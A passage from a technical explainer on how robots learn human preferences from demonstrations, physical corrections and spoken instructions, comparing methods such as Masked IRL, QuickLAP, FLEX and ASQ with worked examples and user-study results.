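1. A language model reads the instruction and a description of the 19 numbers, and marks each number as relevant (1) or irrelevant (0). This list is the mask. For "stay away from the laptop", a good mask keeps the positions of the hand and the laptop.
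2. During training, the computer adds random noise to one irrelevant number at a time and measures how much the reward changes.
3. It adjusts the network to make the demonstrations probable while keeping these changes small.

The third step minimises L_IRL + λL_mask. L_IRL is the usual maximum entropy loss, which is low when the demonstrations are probable. The masking loss, averaged over the demonstrations, is

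L_mask = Σₛ Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) |r(s⁽ʲ⁾ | ℓ) − r(s | ℓ)|,

where ℓ is the instruction, mⱼ is the mask's entry for number j, and s⁽ʲ⁾ is the state s with noise between 0 and 1 added to number j alone. The number λ sets how much the masking loss counts.

When the cup always stood beside the laptop, demonstrations alone couldn't separate three explanations. If the person also says "stay away from the laptop", the language model marks closeness to the cup as irrelevant. The noise averages 0.5, so each state adds, on average, half the absolute value of the cup weight to the masking loss.

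| Explanation | Weights (laptop, cup) | Fit to the demonstrations | Masking loss per state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the laptop | (−4, 0) | Equal | 0 |
| Avoid both | (−2, −2) | Equal | 1 |
| Avoid the cup | (0, −4) | Equal | 2 |

Any λ above zero now selects the first explanation. Adding noise to the cup's number alone has much the same effect as moving the cup away from the laptop, but nobody has to touch the cup or give another demonstration.

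### When the mask is wrong

A simpler method, which Hwang and colleagues call explicit masking, sets every irrelevant number to zero before it reaches the network. It works well if the mask is right, but a language model sometimes marks a relevant number as irrelevant. The network then has no access to that number, and further demonstrations can't restore it.

With the masking loss, the demonstrations can outweigh a language model's mistake about what is relevant. Suppose a laptop stands alone on the left side of the table. The left and right routes are equally long, but the left has a laptop closeness of 1.0 and the right 0.2. The person shows the right route, but the language model has wrongly marked the laptop as irrelevant. Without a laptop weight, the robot gives the demonstrated route a probability of 0.50. A weight of −4 would raise that to 0.96.

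If we treat each route as a single state, the best weight w minimises

log(1 + e^(0.8w)) + 0.5λ|w|.

With λ = 0.1, the best weight is about −3.4, so the robot still learns to avoid the laptop. Once λ reaches 0.8, the best weight is zero, and the robot ignores the laptop as if the number had been deleted. The masking loss tolerates mistakes only if λ is low enough for the amount of evidence. Hwang and colleagues used λ = 10 in simulation and 1 for the real arm, but those values aren't comparable to the ones here because their network has many more inputs and states than this example.

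### How much data the mask saves

Hwang and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated Franka arm that delivers a mug. A simulated person could care about five features: the mug's distance from the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face, and its orientation. Each feature had a weight of 1, −1 or 0. That gives 3⁵ − 1 = 242 possible preferences, excluding the one in which every weight is 0.

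They trained the network on 40 preferences, then briefly trained it further on 30 new ones. To test it, they took pairs of trajectories in new arrangements of the objects and counted how often the learned reward was higher for the better one. They compared Masked IRL with explicit masking and with an older method that gives the network the instruction but no mask.

Masked IRL matched or beat the older method whether a preference depended on few, several or many features. It generalised well from as few as five demonstrations per preference. The older method needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to reach similar accuracy, and explicit masking needed up to 33% more.

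Explicit masking also did well when the researchers supplied perfect masks. It did poorly with the language model's masks, especially with more demonstrations, which fits the idea that further demonstrations can't restore information a mask has removed.

### Stay away from what?

Real instructions are often incomplete. Masked IRL therefore gives a language model the instruction, the demonstration and the shortest path between the demonstration's start and end points. The model has to complete the instruction so that it explains how the demonstration differs from that path.

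In the original mug scene, the shortest path, A, goes straight over the laptop. The person demonstrates path B, which curves round on their own side. Laptop closeness falls from 1.0 on path A to 0.2 on path B, while person closeness rises from 0.2 to 0.8, so "stay away" must refer to the laptop. If the person had said "stay close" with the same demonstration, they would have meant close to themselves.

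The words "stay away" rule out the possibility that the person only wants the mug nearby, but someone who wants both the mug nearby and the laptop avoided could also say them. In the earlier example, the probability of "avoid the laptop" rises from 0.25 to 0.41 and that of "both" from 0.36 to 0.59. Masked IRL would nevertheless mark the person's position as irrelevant, because it treats anything the completed instruction doesn't mention as something the person doesn't care about.

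Hwang and colleagues tested six simple preferences for keeping the mug close to or away from the table, the laptop or the person. Some instructions left out the object ("Stay close") and others left out the relation ("Table"). Over five rounds, the language model gave an average of 1.12 suggestions, which included the right completion 76.4% of the time. Guessing would be right a third of the time when the object is missing and half the time when the relation is missing.

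They also compared the resulting masks with the correct ones. Precision is the share of numbers the mask marks as relevant that are relevant, recall is the share of relevant numbers that the mask includes, and F1 combines the two.

| Instruction given to the language model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Vague, then completed | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Clear from the start | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

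When the instruction was vague, the language model marked too many numbers as relevant. Completing the instruction removed many of the extra numbers but also a few relevant ones. The mask from a clear instruction never left out a relevant number, so the damaging deletions in the first experiment probably came from preferences involving several features or the mug's orientation.

On preferences outside the training set, Masked IRL with completed instructions had a 21.4% higher win rate than the older method trained on the vague instructions. For this comparison, the researchers used the completions from the most accurate of the five rounds, so the result is somewhat optimistic. The approach also assumes that the person departed from the shortest path on purpose. If the arm slid, as in the earlier example, the language model would try to explain the slide as if it were deliberate.

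### Two experts guide a real arm

In the test on a real Franka arm, two experts guided the arm by hand through 1,200 demonstrations, two for each combination of 50 preferences and 12 object arrangements. The researchers then tested preferences that the network hadn't been trained on, using each learned reward to choose the best of the recorded test trajectories.

Masked IRL's choices had 44.8% less regret than the older method's when a language model supplied the masks, and 59.4% less when the masks were perfect. Its rewards also changed less when the researchers added noise to irrelevant numbers, as the masking loss trains them to.

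The gap between 44.8% and 59.4% suggests that better masks would still help. These tests used GPT-4o for the masks and GPT-5 to complete instructions. Stronger models are now available, so a robot built today would probably make fewer of these mistakes. The evidence is weaker for ordinary users, because the experts followed preferences they had been given and the robot only had to pick from trajectories people had already recorded.

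### A push and a sentence in one update

Masked IRL learns from a collection of demonstrations, but a person pushing the arm wants the robot to change its behavior at once. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combines a physical correction and a spoken one in a single update. The first version covered only driving, and the version presented at the 2026 Robotics: Science and Systems conference added a robot arm.

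As before, the robot starts from ΔΦ, the change in features that the push produced. It then calls a language model twice to interpret what the person said, including a description of the scene and ΔΦ each time. In the first call, the model marks each feature i as relevant (rᵢ = 1) or not (rᵢ = 0). In the second, it proposes a change μᵢ to the feature's weight, with a confidence mᵢ between 0 and 1.

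Abi Nader and colleagues treat the proposal as a noisy measurement of how much the person wants the weight to change. They combine it with the push and with a bell-shaped prior centred on the current weight. The most probable new weight is

θᵢ,new = θᵢ + (σᵢ²ΔΦᵢ + μᵢ) / (Λᵢσᵢ² + 1),

with

Λᵢ = 1 / (α(rᵢ + ε)) and σᵢ = k(1 − mᵢ) / (ε′ + mᵢ).

The noise σᵢ is large when the language model's confidence is low, so the push determines the update. When confidence is high, σᵢ is close to zero and the weight changes by about μᵢ. Λᵢ measures how strongly the prior limits changes to the weight. For a feature that the words don't concern, Λᵢ is very large, so the weight barely changes. The tiny constants ε and ε′ prevent division by zero.

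In the earlier example, a person presses the arm down to lower the mug and accidentally tips it, changing height by −0.6 and tilt by +0.2. Here we use α = 0.5 and k = 1, and assume the language model proposes lowering the height weight by 0.5 whenever the person mentions height.

| What the person says | Confidence about height | New weights (height, tilt) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | (−0.30, +0.10) |
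| "Down a bit" | 0.5 | (−0.37, 0) |
| "Keep the mug close to the table" | 0.9 | (−0.50, 0) |

In the first row, the robot uses the same rule as in all-at-once learning from a push, and it learns to tip the mug. Adding a few words about height prevents that. Unlike one-at-a-time learning, adding words also works when the wrist twists a lot.

Here, if the person doesn't mention tilt, the robot keeps its current weight on tilt, whereas Masked IRL would treat it as irrelevant. Keeping the weight seems closer to how people correct each other, since someone who says "lower" usually still cares about spills.

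Words can also help correct for a mistaken push. Suppose a person says "stay away" but pushes the arm toward the laptop, raising closeness by 0.4. From the push alone, the robot would raise the closeness weight by 0.20. If the language model proposes −0.5 with a confidence of 0.5, the words and the push nearly cancel, and the weight changes by −0.03. With a confidence of 0.9, it changes by −0.48.

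To keep the weights stable, Abi Nader and colleagues limited each proposed change to five times the change in the feature during the push. If the push does not change a feature, words about that feature therefore have no effect, however clear they are.

### Where the combined update worked

Abi Nader and colleagues tested the update in a simulated arm scene and a driving simulator. In the arm scene, a green block obstructed the direct path to the goal, and a nearby blue region was safe but lengthened the route. Avoiding the block often meant moving away from the goal, so a push alone could suggest that the person didn't want to reach it. The researchers compared the learned weights with the true ones after scaling both weight vectors to the same length. The error was 0.102 with pushes alone and 0.044 with pushes and words.

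Using the words only to mark which features mattered left the error at 0.100. Ignoring the push in the final update gave an error of 0.043, slightly better than the full method. The benefit in this scene therefore came almost entirely from the language model's proposed changes, although the model's input included what the push did.

The driving scenes contained a traffic cone and, in the harder versions, a puddle and other cars. The simulated driver corrected the car four times in each episode and made one of six remarks, from "Be careful" to "Steer clear of the cone".

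| Scene | Error, pushes alone | Error, pushes and words | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cone | 0.69 | 0.21 | 70% |
| Cone and puddle | 0.59 | 0.08 | 87% |
| Cone, puddle and car, three lanes | 0.45 | 0.35 | 23% |
| The same with more traffic, four lanes | 0.32 | 0.21 | 35% |

The claimed reduction of over 70% holds only for the two simpler scenes. Wording mattered less than one might expect. Averaged over the scenes, the error was between 0.17 and 0.28 for all six remarks, compared with about 0.51 for pushes alone.

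Twelve expert users then tried the arm scene with a Franka robot. They gave the physical part of each correction with a SpaceMouse, a controller that moves in three dimensions, instead of pushing the arm by hand. The full method and the language-only version both outperformed learning from the physical input alone.

Fifteen people without that expertise used a steering wheel to teach the simulated car. The researchers showed them the driving style to teach, and each person used the three methods in turn.

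| Measure | Steering alone | Words alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in what the car learned | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Understood what I wanted (seven-point scale) | 2.03 | 3.40 | 3.83 |
| Worked with me | 2.40 | 3.23 | 3.50 |
| Easy to use | 2.00 | 2.17 | 2.53 |
| Predictable | 2.30 | 2.37 | 2.80 |

Combining steering and words produced significantly lower error than using either alone (p = 0.040 against steering and p = 0.015 against words), and participants preferred the combination. They also rated it significantly higher than steering alone for understanding them and working with them, but not for ease or predictability.

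Words alone did much worse here than in simulation because people rarely spoke in terms of the robot's features. Someone might say "move to the right lane", which doesn't name any feature the car has a weight for. The language model's confidence was then low, and the steering correction counted for more. In other cases, the physical context helped the model interpret the words. When one participant said "coin" instead of "cone", the model interpreted this as "cone" because the scene had a cone but no coin.

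Speed is a practical problem for a household arm. Recording the remark took about a second, transcribing it took one or two more, and each call to the language model took 0.4 to 1.5 seconds. In total, the update took roughly three to six seconds, a large part of the 15-second cup-carrying task from the earlier studies. Abi Nader and colleagues expect smaller models running on the robot to cut this to under a second. They also assume the language model's confidence is well calibrated, but they haven't tested this formally.

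### Naming a missing feature

Neither method can use words about something that the robot doesn't measure. The earlier remedy was for the person to give feature traces. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, let a language model find the missing feature instead. Their method, ALGAE, works in a loop:

1. The robot plans the best path under its current features and weights.
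2. The language model compares this path with the person's demonstration and names one feature that could explain the difference.
3. The model writes a short program that computes the feature, and the robot adds it to the list.
4. The robot learns new weights from the demonstrations and plans again. The loop ends when the robot's path is close enough to the demonstration.

One robot misinterpreted a push as "keep the mug low". A language model could detect that the corrected path goes around the laptop and add distance from the laptop as a candidate feature, so the person wouldn't need to give any traces.

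Peng and colleagues tested ALGAE on a simulated JACO arm carrying a coffee cup, with one feature missing at a time. They moved the relevant object after training and scored the robot's path from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. When the missing feature was laptop distance, ALGAE scored 0.93. Learning from raw states scored 0.38, and a reward written entirely by the language model scored 0.61. When the missing feature was distance from the person, ALGAE and the language model's reward both scored 0.53.

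They also tested ALGAE on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, which had to water a plant, approach a watering can, and carry a wet rag without dripping on a textbook. The room was cluttered, and a language model that wrote the whole reward included features for objects that didn't matter. ALGAE avoided much of this by adding a feature only when the robot's path still differed from the demonstration. However, in simulation it used the true features to compare paths and determine when to stop adding more, and a robot in a home wouldn't have access to those.

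### Adding, widening and removing features

A list that only grows eventually causes trouble of its own. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, a method that can also remove features or make them more general. Each time a person corrects the robot in words, a language model goes through three operations in order:

- **Add.** If no feature on the list covers the correction, the model names a new one and writes code for it.
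- **Generalise.** The model works out the purpose of the correction and, if appropriate, widens a feature to cover other objects that share a relevant property.
- **Mask.** The model checks each feature and removes those that don't matter for the task.

In the main example, a robot arm carries a full cup of coffee. The person wants the cup kept away from all electronics but never says so directly. Somebody rearranges the table between corrections.

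| What is on the table | Correction | Change needed |
|---|---|---|
| A wooden bowl | "Go near the bowl" (the person wrongly thinks it matters) | Add closeness to the bowl |
| The bowl and a laptop | "Don't spill on my laptop" | Add laptop avoidance |
| The bowl, overlapping the laptop | "Wait, ignore the bowl now" | Remove the bowl feature |
| A phone, overlapping the laptop | "Good, don't spill on my laptop" | None for now |
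| The phone without the laptop | "Don't spill on my phone too" | Widen laptop avoidance to all electronics |

In the fourth row, the robot appears to understand the person perfectly, but it avoids the phone only because the phone is next to the laptop. If somebody takes the laptop away, the robot will stop avoiding the phone.

The generalisation depends on labels that the designer attached to each object. The laptop is labelled "rectangular", "metal" and "electronic", and the phone is labelled "lightweight", "metal" and "electronic". Because the objects share two labels, comparing labels alone wouldn't show which one matters. The language model has to supply the fact that coffee damages electronics.

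FLEX uses words only to choose the features, and learns their weights from demonstrations. If someone says "stay even further away from the laptop", FLEX cannot raise the laptop weight in response. QuickLAP could handle that correction if laptop distance was already one of its features.

### FLEX against simpler editing

The researchers first compared FLEX with three other ways of editing the feature list in small grid worlds, where a robot had to avoid hazards such as a hot stove. Seven scenarios covered every combination of the three operations. A score of 1 meant the best possible behaviour.

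| Method | How it edits the list | Lowest to highest average score |
|---|---|---|
| FLEX | Adds, generalises and removes | 0.91 to 1.00 |
| ALGAE | Only adds | 0.59 to 1.00 |
| Remove from a full list | Lists everything it can, then removes | 0.43 to 1.00 |
| Single request | Asks the language model for a complete new list | 0.64 to 0.99 |

The last comparison is the most informative, because that method could also make any of the three changes. Its results were erratic, so breaking the job into separate questions seems to help. In 105 trials of FLEX's individual operations, adding went wrong 8.6% of the time, generalising 5.7% and removing 3.8%. If these errors are independent, about one correction in six would involve at least one of them. FLEX still scored well, so many of the errors probably did little harm.

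A simulated Franka arm was then tested on the coffee sequence and two similar ones, in which it carried a lit candle past flammable objects and a bowling ball past fragile ones. FLEX usually learned the intended reward after one or two corrections, before anyone had mentioned the last object. Its performance stayed high with further corrections, while the other methods got worse as their lists filled with irrelevant features.

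Twelve people, five of whom had little or no experience with robots, then each corrected FLEX, ALGAE and the method that removes features from a full list. Each participant watched the arm's current path and the desired one in simulation, and typed a correction at each of the five stages. The researchers kept participants away from the real arm because some of the weaker methods moved it erratically.

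Participants rated FLEX higher than ALGAE at completing the task (p = 0.035), understanding their intent (p = 0.006) and leaving other things alone (p = 0.047). FLEX differed significantly from the remaining method only in understanding intent (p = 0.031). It didn't score significantly higher for ease of use. The researchers later combined participants' corrections with experts' demonstrations on a real Franka arm, and FLEX learned the right reward by the end of each sequence. Nobody has yet tested the full exchange between an ordinary user and a real arm.

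### From a paintbrush to modelling clay

FLEX changes the features after a correction, whereas *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) leaves the learned reward unchanged and alters how the robot treats new objects. A language model compares a few demonstrations with ordinary paths and summarises what the person seems to want, such as keeping liquids away from electronics. When the robot meets an unfamiliar object, it uses the model to check whether the object plays the same role as one from training. If so, the robot scores the new object as if it were the training object. Otherwise, it treats the new object as irrelevant.

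Suppose a person shows the robot how to pack a paintbrush for an art class. If the robot infers that the purpose is to pack art supplies, it can work out that modelling clay also belongs in the bag, even though clay doesn't resemble a paintbrush in appearance or name. A dish scrubber, which looks like a paintbrush, and a toothbrush, which has a similar name, don't belong there.

The researchers tested GIFT on more than 50 unfamiliar objects in four simulated tasks. GIFT beat the next-best method at predicting which of two trajectories the person would prefer, by 7% when carrying mugs and sweeping up spills and by 20% when packing a bag and filling a drawer. One alternative compared objects by appearance, and another by the meaning of their names. A third used the same language model to match objects without first inferring a purpose, and it often missed objects that mattered. This shows that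 the demonstrations added information beyond the model's general knowledge.

The main risk is that the language model infers a purpose that is too broad or too narrow. From one demonstration with a laptop, it might infer "avoid laptops", "avoid electronics" or "avoid anything expensive". GIFT doesn't measure how uncertain an inference is or refrain from using an uncertain one. The experiments also gave the robot a written description of every object, so they don't show what happens when a camera misidentifies one.

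### What if a household wants something unusual?

All these methods use the language model as a source of common opinion about what matters. That helps when somebody wants the robot to keep coffee away from electronics. But if the laptop is broken and the wooden bowl next to it is an heirloom that water would ruin, a model that completes "stay away" with "from the laptop" would protect the wrong object. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that ALGAE works only when the language model's priors match the desired behaviour. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* reports that FLEX fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences.

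The problem is smaller if the person states the unusual wish in full. *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark that tests language models in the role of a household robot, gives each model the rules of the house. It also reversed the relevant rules in 11 episodes. In 57 cases a model had passed under the original rules, and in 56 of those it also passed under the reversed rules. Models can therefore follow an unfamiliar rule when it is stated. The result doesn't show that they would guess such a rule from "stay away", or apply it sensibly to objects it doesn't mention.

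Demonstrations can also override the common opinion that a language model supplies, if the robot treats it as a prior and not as a fact. Suppose the broken laptop is on the left side of the table and the bowl is on the right, with the same closeness values as in the earlier example of the separated laptop and cup. Based on the language model's output, the robot starts with a 99% probability that the person is protecting the laptop and 1% that they are protecting the bowl. The person then takes the left route, past the laptop, which is about 24.5 times as likely if they are protecting the bowl as if they are protecting the laptop. This demonstration raises the probability of "avoid the bowl" from 1% to 20%, and a second raises it to 86%. But if the robot had used the language model's output to remove the bowl from its features, no number of demonstrations would help.

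By this standard, Masked IRL is the most forgiving of the methods, as long as λ isn't too high. Its tests also included some odd wishes. Half of the preferences with vague instructions were for the mug to be close to something, and one of those things was the laptop. The reported averages don't show whether the odd wishes were harder to learn. QuickLAP almost freezes the weight of any feature that its language model marks as irrelevant, and FLEX deletes such features. If the feature does matter, the person can correct either method by speaking again, but first has to notice the mistake.

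A robot could also learn what is usual in a particular home. *PARAssist* (2026) describes earlier work in which a language model inferred general sorting rules from examples of where one person puts things. *When to Personalize Household Object Search* (2026) combines two guesses about where a missing object might be, one based on people in general and one on the resident's personality traits. The robot decides how much to rely on each guess for each object. A robot learning rewards could do the same, giving less weight to common opinion where households differ a lot. Traits still only support a guess about a person, though, and wouldn't reveal that a particular bowl is an heirloom.

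The user studies of QuickLAP and FLEX did not test this directly, because the researchers chose which preferences participants taught. A language model could easily have guessed most of them, such as keeping coffee away from a laptop. A fairer test would let people bring their own preferences and include some that strangers would find odd. People may also leave out wishes that seem obvious to them, so the robot might never hear about the heirloom unless it asks.

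## A robot that asks for the demonstration it lacks

A robot has to work out what it doesn't know before it can ask a useful question. Suppose a person guides the arm across the table ten times, from different starting points. The mug stays upright every time, but its distance from the laptop varies a lot. The person may not care about the laptop, or they may care but have been concentrating on the coffee, because it's hard to control a mug's angle and its distance from several objects at once. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning treats the variation as a sign that the laptop matters little. This is one case of the general problem of separating what people want from the mistakes they make.

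In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu introduce Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying (ASQ), in which the robot looks for underspecified features and asks about them. They call a feature underspecified if the demonstrations contain too little information to determine its weight.

### A rationality parameter for each feature

The noisily rational model usually has a single β for the whole person. ASQ gives each feature its own:

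P(ξ | θ, β) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁Φ₁(ξ) + β₂θ₂Φ₂(ξ) + … + βₙθₙΦₙ(ξ))

Here βᵢ measures how consistently the person attended to feature i. If βᵢ is zero, the feature's term disappears whatever its weight θᵢ is. Weights of −4 and +4 then predict exactly the same demonstrations, so the robot can't work out which is right, however many it sees. The term also disappears if the person is indifferent to the feature, because then θᵢ is zero.

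With made-up numbers, suppose there are four paths, which pass near the laptop or far from it, with the mug upright or tilted. Two people dislike tilting and attend to it.

| Person | Laptop weight | β for the laptop | Probability of a far path | The same, when asked to think about the laptop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent to the laptop | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cares about it but wasn't attending | −4 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.98 |

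The two people behave differently only after the robot asks its question, which raises the second person's β for the laptop to 1. If the robot starts with even odds that the person cares about the laptop and then sees three new demonstrations that all keep far from it, the probability rises to 0.88.

### Finding the neglected feature

ASQ looks for underspecified features in five steps:

1. A language model removes features that a typical person wouldn't consider necessary for the task, such as the distance from a fork.
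2. The robot calculates how much each remaining feature varies across the demonstrations.
3. It compares each variance with two reference distributions, one for people who attend to the feature and one for people who don't.
4. It calculates a probability for every possible set of underspecified features and picks the most probable set.
5. It names those features and asks for more demonstrations.

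The third step is necessary because a variance is hard to interpret by itself. Distance from a laptop may vary more than a cup's angle only because the person started from different places. Merker and colleagues therefore simulated demonstrators who attended to each possible combination of features. For each combination, they repeatedly drew ten demonstrations and recorded the variances, which roughly followed a chi-squared distribution.

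Suppose the robot compares the observed variances with these distributions and gets the following made-up likelihoods.

| Feature | If the person attended to it | If they didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Tilt | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Laptop distance | 0.1 | 0.6 |

For each explanation, the robot multiplies one number from each row. "Only the laptop is underspecified" gets 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, "neither is" gets 0.08, "both are" gets 0.06 and "only tilt is" gets 0.01. With equal priors, the laptop explanation has a probability of 0.76, so the robot says it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop.

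One reason to remove irrelevant features first is that the number of possible sets doubles with each added feature, from 16 for four features to 256 for eight. Irrelevant features also tend to vary a lot, so the robot would waste questions on them if they stayed in. The multiplication assumes the variances are independent once the robot knows which features the person attended to, but Merker and colleagues acknowledge that features are often correlated in practice.

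The method can't start from one demonstration, because a single value has no variance. Repeating the same path wouldn't help either. If the person in the first mug scene showed path B five times, every feature would stay nearly constant, and the robot would probably conclude that the person had attended to all of them.

### Weighting old and new demonstrations

When people concentrate on the laptop, they may let the mug tip. A robot that pooled all the demonstrations would then learn that tilting is fairly acceptable. ASQ avoids this by using one set of rationality parameters for the original demonstrations and another for the targeted ones. For each set D, the training loss is

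L(D) = −(1/|D|) Σ (β₁θ₁Φ₁(ξ) + … + βₙθₙΦₙ(ξ)) + log Z(θ, β),

where the sum runs over the demonstrations in D, and Z is the usual sum over all the trajectories the person could have chosen. The weights θ are the same for both sets. In the original set, β is low for the underspecified features and high for the rest, and in the targeted set it is the other way round. The robot minimises the average of the two losses, weighted by the number of demonstrations in each set.

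The next table returns to the four paths, with a low β of 0 and a high β of 1.

| | Near the laptop | Tilted |
|---|---|---|
| Ten original demonstrations | 5 | 1 |
| Five targeted demonstrations | 1 | 3 |
| Learned weight if the robot pools them | −0.41 | −1.01 |
| Learned weight if it separates them | −1.39 | −2.20 |

The separated estimate takes the laptop weight only from the targeted demonstrations and the tilt weight only from the original ones. Both features come out as more important than in the pooled estimate. But comparing the two weights now requires assuming that the person attended to the laptop in the targeted demonstrations as closely as they attended to tilt in the originals.

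### Up to five more demonstrations in simulation

Merker and colleagues first tested ASQ on a simulated seven-jointed arm carrying a coffee cup. The four features that mattered were the cup's angle, its height above the table, and its distances from a laptop and a person. The simulated demonstrator gave ten demonstrations that ignored one or two of these, followed by up to five targeted ones. The researchers measured the average true reward of the 20 test trajectories that the learned reward ranked highest.

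They compared ASQ with two robots that asked about random features. One picked new features for every demonstration, and the other asked about the same ones throughout. They also included an "oracle" that always knew which features the demonstrator had ignored.

With one neglected feature, ASQ beat both random methods in all four cases and came close to the oracle. The gain was small when the neglected feature was height above the table, because demonstrations that were good on the other three features happened to be good on height too, and the robot was already doing well before it asked. An underspecified feature therefore isn't always worth asking about, and ASQ doesn't check whether a wrong weight would change the robot's behaviour.

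ASQ kept its advantage when the demonstrator ignored two features, although the size of the advantage depended on which two. It also matched or outperformed the random methods when the researchers added four irrelevant features.

The simulated demonstrator, like those used to produce the reference distributions, attended to each feature either very reliably or not at all. Real people's attention is less clear-cut and can change during a demonstration, so the feature they neglect is probably harder to find.

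### Twelve people teach a Franka arm

In the user study, 12 people guided a real Franka arm by hand. The researchers told them the four goals: keep the mug upright, near the table, away from the laptop and away from people. Each person taught the robot under three conditions. In one, the robot only asked for demonstrations. In another, it first carried out the path it rated best. In the third, it named the feature it was uncertain about, which was distance from a person in one task and distance from the laptop in the other.

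People gave three demonstrations per task. The robot learned a new reward from these and a fixed set of original demonstrations. The table shows how much the normalised reward changed, on a scale where 1 is the full range of true rewards among the test trajectories.

| What the robot did before the demonstrations | Mean change in normalised reward |
|---|---|
| Asked without guidance | −0.018 |
| Showed its current path | −0.016 |
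| Named the uncertain feature | +0.021 |

Naming the feature was significantly better than either alternative (p < 0.001 for both), but the effect was small. The improvement of 0.021 is about 2% of the range, and the gap between naming the feature and giving no guidance is about 4%. In the other two conditions, the robot did slightly worse after three extra demonstrations than before them.

Most of the improvement seems to have come from the weighting. The robot used separate weighting only after naming a feature, because only then was there reason to think people were attending to it. When the researchers pooled the demonstrations from this condition in the ordinary way, the mean change was −0.017, about the same as in the other conditions. When they used separate weighting in all three, the conditions no longer differed significantly (p ≥ 0.183), though naming the feature still did slightly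 better. With only 12 people, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from the question itself.

The question changed how people gave demonstrations. According to the conference version of the study, people said they had emphasised the feature in 23 of 24 tasks after hearing it named, compared with 15 of 24 after watching the robot's path. They also became less careful about the other features, which is the assumption behind the separate weighting. But their average distance from the named object hardly changed. In the laptop task it was 0.380, compared with 0.378 without guidance.

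One reason is that people understood the question in two ways. Some thought they were being asked to show a safe working distance, so they moved closer to the laptop than before. Others moved as far away as they could. The spread between people's averages rose from 0.062 without guidance to 0.137 with it. Merker and colleagues suggest adding a picture of the intended behaviour. Another option would be to ask "how close is too close?", the question that only the first group was answering.

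The study also leaves out two difficulties a robot would face at home. The explanation always named the right feature, so the study tested how well people respond to a correct question but not how often ASQ would ask one. If the robot named the wrong feature, it would discount good demonstrations of that feature and ask for ones it didn't need. The researchers had also told everyone to care about all four goals, so nobody was indifferent to the laptop, and the study didn't test whether ASQ can tell indifference from inattention. Merker and colleagues propose that the robot could ask whether a feature matters before asking for demonstrations of it.

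The question didn't make teaching noticeably easier. Average workload on a 100-point scale was 25.6 when the robot named the feature, 28.1 without guidance and 28.3 after people watched the robot, and the differences weren't significant. Five people preferred hearing the feature named, five preferred watching the robot, and two preferred no guidance. Some of those who preferred watching said it gave them a specific robot path to correct.

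### Choosing two paths to compare

Someone who struggled to keep the mug away from the laptop may struggle again if the robot asks for another demonstration. The robot could instead show two paths and ask which is better. The answer gives the robot at most one bit of information, the amount in a coin toss, so the choice of paths matters a lot.

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, had the robot choose the pair whose answer should rule out the largest share of the possible weights. If P(q) is the probability that the robot assigns to answer q, the pair's score is

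1 − Σ P(q)².

The score is highest when the robot considers both answers equally likely. In a driving simulation, this method learned the reward faster than methods that didn't choose their questions.

Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, found a flaw in this rule. If the robot shows the same path twice, the person can only guess, so both answers are equally likely and the useless question gets the highest possible score. In a less extreme case, a robot car might ask whether someone would rather merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour, which nobody can answer reliably.

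They propose maximising the information gain instead:

gain = H(q) − average over θ of H(q | θ)

H is entropy, which is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain answer. The first term measures how unsure the robot is about what the person will say. The second measures how unsure the person would be, averaged over the weights they might have. A good question is therefore one where the robot can't predict the answer but the person finds it easy to answer.

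Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to two explanations, "avoid the laptop" and "avoid the person", each with a weight of −4 on closeness. A path has a closeness of 1.0 to anything it passes and 0.2 to anything it avoids.

| The two paths | Score under the older rule | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| The same path twice | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| One passes the laptop, the other passes the person | 0.50 | 0.76 bits |
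| One passes both, the other passes neither | 0.08 | 0 bits |

The older rule can't distinguish between the first and second questions. The third question is easy for the person to answer, but both explanations predict the same answer, so the robot learns nothing from it.

Bıyık and colleagues tested both rules with 15 people in two simulations and 12 people watching a real Fetch arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule produced which question. People found the information-gain questions significantly easier in all three settings (p < 0.005). In both simulations, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions (p < 0.05).

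### Demonstrations first, then questions

In the full method by Bıyık and colleagues, the robot first receives a demonstration and then asks for comparisons. They prove that under the noisily rational model, this order provides at least as much information as asking for comparisons first. A demonstration provides the same information whenever it arrives, but the robot can choose better questions after seeing one. In their simulations, the order made only a small difference.

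Having even one demonstration made a large difference. With one demonstration and ten comparisons, the robot learned as much as it did from 20 comparisons alone in a simulated arm task, 30 in a driving task and 35 in Lunar Lander. More demonstrations weren't always better. In the arm task, starting with three was worse than starting with one, because good demonstrations are harder to give in that task and poor ones made the robot too confident in the wrong weights.

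Fifteen people then taught a real Fetch arm, which they controlled from a keyboard, to reach a goal while avoiding a box and staying low. In one version they gave five demonstrations, and in the other they gave one and answered 15 comparisons, which the robot chose with the older rule. They rated the robot that asked questions as better at the task and preferred that way of teaching (p < 0.05 for both). Some robots trained only on demonstrations gave so much weight to avoiding the box that they didn't try to reach the goal when the box was closer.

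However, people didn't find the version with questions easier (p = 0.297). The robot took about 45 seconds to prepare each question, or over 11 minutes for 15 questions, and several people complained about the wait.

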